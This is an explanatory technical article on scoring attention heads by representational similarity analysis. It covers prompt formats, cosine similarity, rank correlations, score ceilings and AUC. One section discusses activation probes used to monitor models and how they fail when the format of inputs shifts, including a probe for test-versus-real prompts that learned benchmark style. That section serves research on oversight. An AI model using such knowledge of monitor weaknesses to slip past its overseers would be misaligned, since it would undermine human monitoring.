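# Representational similarity analysis of attention heads: scoring model components by how consistently they encode a concept across formats

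## What the method measures and where it came from

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) of attention heads is a method for finding the parts of a language model that encode a concept in the same way across prompt formats. For example, a prompt can illustrate the concept "antonym" with a list of English pairs (resistant and susceptible, posterior and anterior), a list of French pairs, or a few multiple-choice questions whose right answer is a letter in brackets. A model could answer all of these prompts correctly using separate mechanisms for each format, so researchers examine its internal vectors. They score each attention head, a small component of which large models contain thousands, by whether its outputs are more alike for prompts that share a concept than for prompts that do not.

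### Heads, the residual stream and the last token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as a code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing of its own.

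Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, which transforms every token's vector separately, and a set of attention heads working in parallel, which bring in information from other tokens. For the last token of a prompt, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$. A head computes a "value" vector from the current token and each earlier one, averages these with weights that depend on how well each token matches the current position, and multiplies the average by a matrix of its own. The result is $a_{\ell j}$. Descriptions of transformers usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream. Scoring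 heads one by one depends on that equivalence: since the contributions add up, a researcher can take out a single one and study it alone. There are plenty to study. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the model that Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, examined most closely, has 5,120 heads.

The prompts in this research rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. A prompt contains several input–output pairs and then a new input for the model to complete, but it doesn't name the relation between inputs and outputs. If the model answers "bald" after "hairy", it must have inferred from the pairs that the task is to give opposites, and that information must be available where the model produces its answer.

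That place is the last token, where the model predicts the next token from the final state of the residual stream. Each position in a model of this type can use only the text up to that point, so no position before the last has access to all the examples and the complete query. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, concentrated on attention heads because they are the only components that move information between positions. They first tested whether the last token carries the task by averaging the residual stream there over many antonym prompts, then adding the average to the stream while the model processed a single new word with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, this produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) adds evidence that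 the position matters. Vectors taken from other tokens in the prompt mostly failed to transfer the task, and the effective ones came from the colon just before an answer.

### Cosine similarity

Calling two head outputs "alike" requires a measure. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

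Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 even though the second vector is twice as long. By comparison, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. A head therefore counts as perfectly consistent if its outputs on English and French prompts point in the same direction, even if the French outputs are much weaker.

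### A method from neuroscience

RSA predates the transformer. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it as a way to relate measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models. A scanner records activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue, and nobody knows which voxel should match which artificial unit in a model. They called this the correspondency problem. A similar problem arises when comparing two people's brains, different species, or recordings from a scanner and from electrodes on the scalp.

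They avoided this problem by comparing similarities instead of activity. Suppose a person and a model receive the same pictures. For every pair of pictures, the researcher measures how different the person's two brain responses are, often as 1 minus their correlation, and enters the values in a square table with one row and one column per picture. This table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The researcher then makes the same table for the model. Because the rows and columns of both tables are pictures rather than voxels or units, the researcher can correlate the tables cell by cell. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini demonstrated the method with brain scans of people looking at objects, relating two visual areas to models ranging from very simple to complex.

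Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick" and interpret it geometrically. Each response is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the table lists the distances between points. These distances carry more information than a test of whether two classes are distinguishable. For example, a head's outputs might form two large clusters, one for multiple-choice prompts and one for lists, even if a classifier can use those outputs to separate antonym prompts from plural prompts perfectly. RSA would detect the clusters, which the classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal.

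The dimensions of two attention heads have no natural one-to-one match. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and that two heads can add their outputs to entirely separate parts of the residual stream. The stream's coordinates are also arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Comparing two heads number by number therefore reveals little. Rotation does not change cosine similarities, and a table of them has the same prompts as its rows and columns for every head in every model, so researchers can compare the tables instead.

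### Comparing a head with a hypothesis

The other table in the comparison need not come from another system. A researcher can write it by hand, as a statement of which prompts ought to resemble each other. Consider four prompts: antonym and plural, each as a list and as a multiple-choice question. They form six pairs. A design matrix for concept has a 1 for the two antonym prompts, a 1 for the two plural prompts and a 0 for the other four pairs. A design matrix for format has its 1s elsewhere, at the pair of lists and the pair of multiple-choice questions. The concept score of a head is the rank correlation between the head's similarities and the concept design matrix. (The head studies mostly tabulate similarity, not dissimilarity, which only reverses the sign.)

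Pinier and colleagues used RSA to give attention heads both a "brain score" and a concept score in the same experiment. The task was to complete abstract sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People had completed them with icons while researchers recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, and models completed them with words or symbols. To get the brain score, they compared each head's table of dissimilarities among the eight sequence patterns with the same table from the human EEG. To get the concept score, they ran 1,200 versions of the task that varied the pattern, the alphabet (English words, German words or symbols) and the response format, and compared each head's dissimilarity table with a design matrix marking which items shared a pattern.

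Across the heads of a model, the correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.10 over 17 models, ranging from −0.20 to 0.33. A head can match the human data without grouping prompts by concept, or vice versa. A high RSA score therefore means little unless the reader knows what was in the table the head was compared with. Scoring heads for concepts uses a table built from the hypothesis.

### From function vectors to concept vectors

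Todd and colleagues had found their heads by activation patching. They copied a head's output from runs on intact prompts into a run on a prompt with scrambled examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They named the sum of the most effective heads' outputs a function vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the "task vector", which researchers take from the whole residual stream without choosing heads. Function vectors also work in prompts unlike the ones they came from. Given the opening 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J continued with an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym function vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

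Results like that encouraged researchers to treat a function vector as the model's representation of the concept itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this against an explicit definition. A network $f$ has "conceptual invariance" if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$ that expresses the concept and every change $t$ that preserves its meaning, such as a change of language or format. Function vectors did not pass. Those from English and foreign-language lists grouped by concept, but those from multiple-choice prompts formed a cluster of their own in which antonym questions and category questions looked much the same.

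Patching's selection criterion is more likely than its data to explain why the heads it finds are sensitive to format. Patching picks heads that raise the probability of the correct next token, and in a multiple-choice prompt that token is a letter, so a head can score well because its output carries information about the format. The original patching used only one format for each concept, but when Opiełka and colleagues repeated it for antonyms with English, French and multiple-choice prompts together, 89% of the 100 top-ranked heads stayed the same.

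They proposed selecting heads by RSA instead, ranking them by concept score and summing the outputs of the top few to form a concept vector. In the 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues extended this to seven concepts and four models, and found that the two criteria select largely different heads. The definition that motivated the score requires exact equality under every meaning-preserving change. The score is much weaker, since it measures only a tendency across the three formats in the prompt set.

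### Why format matters for oversight

Developers already monitor models through their internal activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. Probes add little compute because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work that informed Google's use of probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks. The main weakness they report is that probes fail when inputs differ from the training data. Probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them.

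A probe meant to detect a concept can detect format instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and it was almost perfect on prompts like those in its training set. But it also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in the style of a benchmark, and it missed all of the conversational prompts that stood in for casually worded tests. It had learned to detect the style of a benchmark. After Devbunova retrained the probe on data that varied purpose and format independently, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the original failure, because the casual "tests" and the casual requests came from different datasets and the retrained probe may have learned to tell the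 datasets apart.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probe accuracy similarly fell from 100% to chance once the analysis removed format features, including the source of each question. That correction would also remove any real difference in reasoning that coincided with the source, so the result casts more doubt on the probe than on whether the model has such a difference.

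Better training data may not be enough if the model's own representation shifts with the wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured how well probes separate true statements from false ones after typos, odd word order or translation. They trained and tested each probe on the altered statements, so a poor result points to the representation rather than to a probe facing unfamiliar input. Separation was close to perfect on the simplest dataset in its original wording but got steadily worse as the statements looked less like the model's training text.

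Haller and colleagues took their activations from the whole residual stream, where the outputs of all the heads are mixed. If some heads encode a concept consistently while others blend it with format, a monitor that used only the consistent heads might be more reliable when the wording changes. Nobody has shown this for a concept that matters to safety. The heads that Opiełka and colleagues scored encode relations such as antonym and singular to plural. A prompt set that presents the same deception in several formats would be much harder to write.

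## The prompts, the formats and the vector taken from each head

Conceptual invariance, $f(t(x)) = f(x)$, has to hold for every change $t$ that preserves meaning. Opiełka and colleagues compared it to the way an image network can represent an object identically wherever it appears in a picture. They said $t$ might change the language, the format or the modality (text or pictures, for instance). No experiment can cover every such change, so a concept score reflects only the ones that the researchers built into their prompts, and a head that scores well could still behave differently under a change they left out.

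All three studies of attention heads use only text, so none tests the effect of modality. They all convey the task through worked examples, and none includes a prompt that simply asks for the opposite of "hairy", which a person would consider the same task. That omission could matter, because Opiełka and colleagues cite evidence that the method of prompting changes which internal representation of a task drives the answer. The studies also omit smaller variations, using one layout per format, whereas Todd and colleagues had tested function vectors on 20 templates with different prefixes and separators.

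### Seven concepts in three formats

The February 2026 paper covers seven concepts: antonym (hot, cold), category (apple, fruit), cause and effect (rain, wet), synonym (big, large), translation (house, maison), past tense (run, ran) and plural (cat, cats). Opiełka and colleagues wrote each concept in three formats, which makes 21 datasets, and built 50 prompts per dataset, or 1,050 in all. Two formats are open-ended, one in English and one in French or Spanish. Their prompts give five worked examples, and the model must produce the answer itself. The third format is multiple choice, always in English, with only three examples because the prompts are long and take more compute to run.

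The table shows shortened antonym prompts. The French one comes from the poster that Opiełka and colleagues made for the ICLR 2026 conference.

| Format | Shortened prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | resistant → susceptible; posterior → anterior; hairy → | a word, such as "bald" |
| Open-ended, French | heureux → triste; grande → | a French word, such as "petite" |
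| Multiple choice, English | unveil: (a) optional (b) mild (c) con (d) conceal → (d); minute: (a) conservative (b) hour (c) retail (d) awake → ( | the letter b |

Most of the word pairs come from Todd and colleagues. Opiełka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate about 1,000 pairs each for the category and cause-and-effect concepts, then removed duplicates and longer phrases. The French and Spanish versions came from the translation service DeepL.

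For each multiple-choice question, they combined the right answer with three random answers from the same concept's list and shuffled the four. The options in a plural question are therefore all plurals, so grammatical form doesn't reveal the answer. But a random option is rarely related to the query. In the table, "hour" is a doubtful opposite of "minute", yet it is the obvious choice because no other option is related to "minute". A model could get many of these questions right by picking the word most closely related to the query, without inferring which relation the examples illustrate.

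Switching from open-ended to multiple choice also changes several things at once. The 2025 paper lists the type of question, the type of answer (a letter instead of a word) and whether the answer already appears in the prompt. In the 2026 set, the number of examples changes as well. This may matter, since concept scores in the 2025 study rose with the number of examples up to about five. If a head's outputs differ between the two formats, the main prompt set can't show which of these changes is responsible. Opiełka and colleagues tested the effect of the letters with extra multiple-choice prompts whose options were unlabelled, so that the model answers with the word itself. Function vectors still grouped these prompts by format, so the letters cannot be the whole explanation.

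The token at which the researchers read each head's output also seems to differ between formats. In the paper's appendix, the open-ended example stops after "A:", while the multiple-choice example stops after an opening bracket, so that only a letter remains to predict. A head's output depends partly on the token at its position, so some of the difference between formats could come from punctuation. In the steering experiments, however, function vectors from multiple-choice prompts pushed the model to write an opening bracket, which could mean that those prompts stopped one token earlier, before the bracket. A vector that carried the multiple-choice layout in general might have the same effect.

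### The other two prompt sets

The 2025 set has three verbal concepts (translation, antonym and category), each again in two open-ended versions and one multiple-choice version. Each dataset has 50 prompts, with five examples per prompt. The second language is French for antonym and Spanish for category. For translation, one dataset goes from English to French and another from German to Spanish. These two datasets share no language, so a head whose outputs match across them can't be encoding one particular language pair.

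Opiełka and colleagues also included two relations they call abstract, "previous" and "next". One version uses familiar lists, where Monday is followed by Tuesday, December by January and a by b. The other two versions use arbitrary rows of letters or words, with an asterisk as a marker and dots as filler. Given `. a c . * b . d`, the "previous" answer is c, the nearest letter before the asterisk.

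Someone has to judge whether these versions preserve the meaning, which is harder here than for English and French. Naming the day after Monday requires remembering a list, while finding the letter before an asterisk requires only reading the prompt. No head scored well on these two concepts. Opiełka and colleagues attribute this to the model lacking a general concept of "next", but the two tasks may not share a concept in the sense the definition requires.

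In the sequence task that Pinier and colleagues used in September 2026, each concept is a pattern of eight elements that doesn't depend on word meaning: AAABAAAB, ABABCDCD, ABBAABBA, ABBACDDC, ABBCABBC, ABCAABCA, ABCDDCBA or ABCDEEDC. The model has to supply the eighth element, so "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" should lead to "risk". Each item begins with three solved examples that have the same pattern but different words. There are 1,200 items, 25 for each combination of pattern, alphabet (English, German or symbols) and response format (open-ended or multiple choice).

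This design is cleaner in some respects. It includes multiple-choice prompts in German, whereas the verbal sets have none in French or Spanish. The verbal sets therefore can't show whether a head that encodes a concept consistently across a change of language, and across a change of response format, would still do so when both change together. The two response formats are also more alike. A multiple-choice prompt lists four candidate words or symbols, and the model answers with one of them rather than with a letter. Both formats give three examples and end with "Answer:", so the vector always comes from the same token.

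The wrong options are other elements of the sequence and, if there are too few of those, unused words from the same alphabet. AAABAAAB has only two distinct elements, so two of its wrong options must be new words, while ABCDEEDC needs none. The options therefore contain a clue to the pattern in the multiple-choice half of the prompts.

Many of the 1,200 items are hard for the models. In a separate evaluation on newly generated items, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.0% correctly in open-ended English but only 68.5% in English multiple choice. On symbol prompts, accuracy for this model and the 8B version ranged from 18.5% to 33.0%. Todd and colleagues averaged head outputs only over prompts that the model answered correctly, but Pinier and colleagues scored heads on every item. If the model did not infer the pattern from a symbol prompt, a head has nothing consistent to encode there, and its score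 falls for reasons unrelated to format.

There are also reasons to keep the failures. In the 2025 study, heads sometimes encoded the right concept even when the final answer was wrong. Low accuracy can also result from how the prompt is presented. When Pinier and colleagues added the chat formatting that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct normally receives, its accuracy on symbol multiple choice rose from 33.5% to 80.5%. The head scores come from prompts without that formatting.

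### Before or after the output projection

From each prompt the researchers keep one vector per head, at the last token. Two different vectors could fill that role. One is the head's weighted average of value vectors, $z$, and the other is its contribution to the residual stream, $a$:

$$a = Wz$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, $z$ has 128 numbers and $a$ has 8,192, as many as the residual stream. The matrix $W$ is the head's block of the layer's output projection matrix. Pinier and colleagues record $z$, at the input to the output projection. Both papers by Opiełka and colleagues instead follow the notation of Todd and colleagues and define a head's output as $a$, a term in the residual-stream sum.

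The choice can change the cosine similarities. For two prompts with averages $z_1$ and $z_2$, the similarity after the projection is

$$\cos(Wz_1, Wz_2) = \frac{z_1^\top W^\top W z_2}{\sqrt{z_1^\top W^\top W z_1}\,\sqrt{z_2^\top W^\top W z_2}}$$

This equals $\cos(z_1, z_2)$ for every pair of vectors only if $W$ stretches all directions by the same factor ($W^\top W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix), and training does not require $W$ to do so.

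Suppose that a toy head's vector $z$ has just two numbers. The first is 1 for antonym prompts and −1 for plural prompts, and the second is 1 for the list format and −1 for multiple choice. An antonym list then gives (1, 1), an antonym multiple-choice prompt gives (1, −1) and a plural list gives (−1, 1).

| Pair of prompts | Similarity before $W$ | After, if $W$ triples the first number | After, if $W$ triples the second number |
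|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym list and antonym multiple choice | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Antonym list and plural list | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The pair with a shared concept and the pair with a shared format are equally similar before the projection, but afterward the head could seem to encode almost only the concept or almost only the format, depending on $W$.

For claims about what a head contributes to the model, $a$ is the better choice because it is what the later layers receive. Cosine similarities between values of $z$ also depend partly on an arbitrary feature of how the model stores its weights. Let $W_V$ be the matrix that produces the value vectors, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Replacing $W_V$ with $AW_V$ and $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ would leave $a$ and the model's answers unchanged, but $z$ would become $Az$, and its cosine similarities could be very different. (Several heads share one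 $W_V$ in Llama 3.1, so the $W$ of each of those heads would need the same correction.)

$z$ has the advantage of being 64 times smaller in this model, which makes thousands of heads and 1,200 prompts easier to handle. It also preserves information that the head gathers but $W$ then suppresses.

It is unclear how much the choice matters in real models, since the three papers do not compare the two readings. The effect may be small, because the concept score uses only the ranking of the similarities, and a distortion that preserves the ranking does not change the score. Still, concept scores from the September study and the earlier papers are not strictly the same measurement, even for the same head and prompts.

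None of the three papers links to code, so the equations are the main evidence for which vector the earlier studies took from each head. The steering experiments offer a little evidence for $a$, because Opiełka and colleagues add concept vectors to the residual stream, and only $a$ has the right number of dimensions for that. But they could have computed the scores from $z$ and used $a$ only for steering. The distinction doesn't matter for ablation, because Pinier and colleagues remove a head by setting $z$ to zero, which makes $a$ zero too.

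## From similarity matrix to score

The three studies of attention heads turn vectors into scores in the same way, whichever vector they record. For a set of $N$ prompts, the calculation for one head has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of the head's $N$ vectors, which gives its $N \times N$ similarity matrix.
2. Write the design matrix for one attribute, such as concept, with the prompts in the same order.
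3. Keep only the cells below the diagonal in each matrix.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of cells. The result is the head's score for that attribute.

A design matrix doesn't depend on the head, so researchers write it once and reuse it for every head. In February 2026, Opiełka and colleagues used one matrix for concept and one for question type (open-ended or multiple choice). The question-type matrix has a 1 for an English list paired with a French list, since both are open-ended. In their 2025 study, they also scored heads for the language of the answer, the type of answer and whether the answer appears in the prompt. Pinier and colleagues scored heads for pattern, response format and alphabet.

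The third step removes cells that add no information. The matrices are symmetric, so every cell above the diagonal repeats one below it. Each diagonal cell compares a prompt with itself, so it is 1 in both matrices for any head and would inflate the correlation. The 1,050 prompts of February 2026 give 550,725 distinct pairs.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations because a hypothesis about a representation can rarely predict more than the order of the similarities. A design matrix, for example, predicts that same-concept pairs will be more similar than other pairs, but not by how much.

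### A worked example

For example, four prompts that present concepts A and B in both open-ended and multiple-choice form make six pairs. The table gives the similarity of each pair in two hypothetical heads, with ranks in brackets.

| Pair | Same concept | Same format | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A open, A multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 (6) | 0.3 (4) |
| B open, B multiple choice | 1 | 0 | 0.7 (5) | 0.2 (3) |
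| A open, B open | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (4) | 0.9 (6) |
| A multiple choice, B multiple choice | 0 | 1 | 0.2 (2) | 0.8 (5) |
| A open, B multiple choice | 0 | 0 | 0.4 (3) | 0.1 (2) |
| A multiple choice, B open | 0 | 0 | 0.1 (1) | 0.05 (1) |

(The numbers are chosen to be easy to rank. Real vectors could not produce head 2's exact values, but they could produce values in the same order, and the score uses only the order.)

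In the concept column, the four 0s occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets rank 2.5. The two 1s occupy ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, which puts the 0s 1 below average and the 1s 2 above it. To correlate these with head 1's ranks, multiply the deviations pair by pair, add them up and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares, which are 12 and 17.5:

$$\rho = \frac{2(2.5 + 1.5) - (0.5 - 1.5 - 0.5 - 2.5)}{\sqrt{12 \times 17.5}} = \frac{12}{14.49} = 0.83$$

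Head 2's same-concept pairs have ranks 4 and 3, half a rank above average and half a rank below. These deviations cancel out, as do those of the other four pairs, so head 2's concept score is 0. When the format column replaces the concept column, head 1 scores −0.21 and head 2 scores 0.83. Including the diagonal would have raised head 2's concept score from 0 to 0.59.

Head 2 may still carry information about the concept despite its score of 0. Among the four pairs that differ in format, both same-concept similarities (0.3 and 0.2) are higher than the different-concept ones (0.1 and 0.05). But the two pairs that share a format have different concepts and are far more similar than any of these, which cancels the advantage.

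Because the score depends on ranks, a few extreme values have little influence. A third head with same-concept similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 and other similarities of 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 would have a concept score of 0.83, the same as head 1. An ordinary correlation on the raw similarities would give this head 0.75 and head 1 0.85, because 0.9 is so far from the third head's other values. The score also doesn't measure how large the gap is between same-concept pairs and the rest. If head 1's six similarities all lay between 0.500 and 0.505, in the same order, it would still score 0.83.

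### The probability behind the score

Head 1 ranks both same-concept pairs above all the others, which is the best possible ranking, yet it scores 0.83 rather than 1. Rewriting the score as a probability shows why.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. Here the classifier would guess from a head's similarities whether two prompts share a concept. The AUC is then the chance that a randomly chosen same-concept pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-concept pair, counting a tie as half. Head 1 has an AUC of 1. Head 2 has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, because each of its same-concept pairs is more similar than two of the four different-concept pairs and less similar than the other two.

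Let $M$ be the number of pairs and $f$ the share of them that have the same concept, so that there are $n_1 = fM$ same-concept pairs and $n_0 = (1-f)M$ different-concept pairs. Suppose also that no two of the head's similarities are exactly equal. Its ranks are then the whole numbers from 1 to $M$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{(M^2-1)/12}$. The correlation between the ranks and a variable with only two values depends on the gap between the mean rank of same-concept pairs, $\bar R_1$, and the mean rank of different-concept pairs, $\bar R_0$:

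$$\rho = \sqrt{f(1-f)} \; \frac{\bar R_1 - \bar R_0}{\sqrt{(M^2-1)/12}}$$

The AUC determines that gap. A pair's rank is 1 plus the number of pairs below it. On average, a same-concept pair has $(n_1 - 1)/2$ of its own kind below it and $n_0 \cdot \text{AUC}$ of the other kind. A different-concept pair has $(n_0 - 1)/2$ of its own kind below it and $n_1(1 - \text{AUC})$ of the other. Subtracting one total from the other gives

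$$\bar R_1 - \bar R_0 = M\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and therefore

$$\rho = \sqrt{3f(1-f)} \; (2\,\text{AUC} - 1) \; \frac{M}{\sqrt{M^2-1}}$$

For six pairs the last factor is 1.014. With hundreds of thousands of pairs it is indistinguishable from 1, which leaves

$$\rho = \sqrt{3f(1-f)} \; (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$$

In the worked example $f$ is 1/3, so the square root is 0.816. Multiplying by 1.014 gives head 1's score of 0.83.

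*Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) also found that Spearman's correlation with a binary variable is a linear function of the AUC, with constants that depend on how common the 1s are. The paper's constants do not apply to head scores because its version of Spearman's formula does not average tied ranks. That formula would give a head at chance in the February 2026 design a value of 2.27, but an ordinary correlation cannot exceed 1.

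### A perfect head scores less than 1

A head with an AUC of 1 gets a score of $\sqrt{3f(1-f)}$, which is the maximum when no similarities are tied. This maximum is 0.866 when half of all pairs share the attribute, and it falls as that fraction moves away from half in either direction. The maximums for each study can be calculated from its numbers of prompts.

| Study | Attribute | Pairs that share it | All pairs | $f$ | Ceiling |
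|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Concept (three verbal concepts) | 33,525 | 101,025 | 0.332 | 0.816 |
| March 2025 | Concept (previous and next) | 22,350 | 44,850 | 0.498 | 0.866 |
| February 2026 | Concept | 78,225 | 550,725 | 0.142 | 0.605 |
| February 2026 | Question type | 305,725 | 550,725 | 0.555 | 0.861 |
| September 2026 | Pattern | 89,400 | 719,400 | 0.124 | 0.571 |
| September 2026 | Alphabet | 239,400 | 719,400 | 0.333 | 0.816 |
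| September 2026 | Response format | 359,400 | 719,400 | 0.500 | 0.866 |

The ceilings exist because a correlation of 1 requires each list to determine the order of the other. A head's similarities can perfectly determine whether two prompts share a concept, but not the other way around, because the design matrix has only two values and the head's similarities have hundreds of thousands. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) discusses this "attainability problem" and shows that every symmetric measure of association has it. No such measure can equal 1 if and only if one variable perfectly predicts the other, since prediction may work in only one direction.

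They drop the symmetry and divide the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the variance of the outcome's ranks alone, where the outcome is the variable to be predicted. For head 1 in the worked example, with the design matrix as the outcome, that is 12 divided by 12, or 1. When the outcome is binary, the result equals $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$. For a head without ties, the result equals its Spearman score divided by the ceiling.

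A head that strictly satisfied the definition of conceptual invariance would produce a single vector for each concept, so its same-concept similarities would all tie at 1. In the February 2026 design, these ties would raise the maximum score only from 0.605 to 0.606 if the similarities between different concepts still varied. To score 1, the head would also have to make every two concepts equally dissimilar, with antonym as far from synonym as from singular-to-plural. Concepts can be format-independent without being equally dissimilar, and a model might well represent related concepts in related ways.

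The ceilings change how some published scores should be interpreted. Opiełka and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best head for verbal concepts scored 0.75. The ceiling was 0.816, so the head's AUC was about 0.96, meaning that a random same-concept pair was more similar than a random different-concept pair about 96% of the time. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. If that score used only the prompts for those two concepts, the best AUC was at most 0.59, which is close to chance. The contrast between the two kinds of concept remains after the conversion and even grows slightly.

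Scores from different studies need the same conversion to AUC. A concept score of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.81 in the 2025 verbal set, 0.91 in the February 2026 set and 0.94 in the September 2026 set. Much of the difference comes from the number of concepts, because with $k$ equally common concepts the share of same-concept pairs is about $1/k$. With twenty concepts, the highest possible concept score would be about 0.38. Adding concepts to the prompts would therefore lower the top scores even if the heads separated the new concepts as cleanly as the old ones.

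Concept and format scores for the same head aren't on one scale either. Suppose a head in the February 2026 design has a concept score of 0.50 and a question-type score of 0.60. Dividing each score by its ceiling reverses their order, so the head encodes concept more strongly than format. The AUC is 0.91 for concept and 0.85 for question type.

This does not affect the main comparison by Opiełka and colleagues, who found that concept vectors have higher concept scores and lower question-type scores than function vectors. For each score, they compared the two kinds of vector on the same design matrix, so the ceiling is the same for both. In 2025 they did compare attributes with each other, and concluded that the heads in the function vector are particularly sensitive to question type. Unequal ceilings are unlikely to explain that result, because the ceilings were similar. The ceiling was 0.816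 for concept and either 0.81 or 0.86 for question type, depending on whether they included the prompts for "previous" and "next".

The brain scores of Pinier and colleagues have yet another scale. Both tables behind a brain score contain graded dissimilarities, so a perfect match would score 1, whereas the maximum concept score in the same study is 0.571. Comparing a head's two scores directly would therefore be misleading. Pinier and colleagues instead ranked all the heads by each score and correlated the rankings, which the ceilings don't affect because each applies equally to every head.

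### Which rank correlation to use

The head studies use Spearman's correlation with design matrices that consist almost entirely of ties. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a instead in a similar case, when researchers compare a model that predicts ties with one that makes more detailed predictions.

Tau-a compares how two matrices order every pair of cells. A pair scores +1 if its cells are in the same order in both matrices, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and 0 if they are tied in either matrix. Tau-a is the average of these scores over all pairs, including tied ones.

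A small example shows why ties matter. Suppose that four cells have a true order of 1, 2, 3, 4, but the middle two are so close together that noise swaps them in 40% of measurements. The true model predicts the full order. A simplified model predicts a tie between the middle two and is otherwise correct. Their average scores are:

| Coefficient | True model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.92 | 0.95 |
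| Tau-a | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The true model is right about the middle two more often than not, but with Spearman's correlation it scores lower on average than a simplified model that makes no prediction about them. The true model's score drops to 0.8 when its prediction is wrong, while the simplified model always scores 0.95. With tau-a, a tie scores the same as a random guess would on average, so any prediction that is right more than half the time raises a model's average score. Kriegeskorte's lecture slides, *Advanced topics in RSA*, show the same effect in simulations, where tau-a identifies the true model more often than Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation or two other versions of Kendall's tau.

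The drawback of tau-a is speed. Comparing every cell with every other would take about 152 billion comparisons per head in the February 2026 design. Schütt and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, propose a faster alternative that treats ties in much the same way. Their coefficient, $\rho_a$, is the average Spearman correlation that would result from breaking all ties at random. No random draws are necessary, because the average has a simple formula:

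$$\rho_a = \frac{12\,\bar{x}^\top \bar{y}}{n^3 - n} - \frac{3(n+1)}{n-1}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two lists of ranks, with tied values given their average rank, and $n$ is the number of cells. In the four-cell example, the simplified model scores 0.90 and the true model 0.92, so the true model again scores higher.

Nili and colleagues' advice is for comparing several candidate models against a single set of measurements, whereas a researcher looking for concept heads compares thousands of heads against a single design matrix. With a binary design matrix and no ties among a head's similarities, each coefficient equals $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ multiplied by a number that depends only on $f$. The last two columns give the resulting ceilings for February 2026.

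| Coefficient | Value for a large number of pairs | Concept ceiling | Question-type ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | $\sqrt{3f(1-f)}\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$ | 0.605 | 0.861 |
| $\rho_a$ | $3f(1-f)\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$ | 0.366 | 0.741 |
| Tau-a | $2f(1-f)\,(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$ | 0.244 | 0.494 |
| Rescaled AUC | $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ | 1 | 1 |

Since $f$ is the same for every head, all four scores rank the heads identically, so a concept vector built from the top few heads would be the same whichever score is used. The slow direct computation of tau-a is also unnecessary, because sorting a head's similarities once gives the AUC, and multiplying by a constant gives tau-a.

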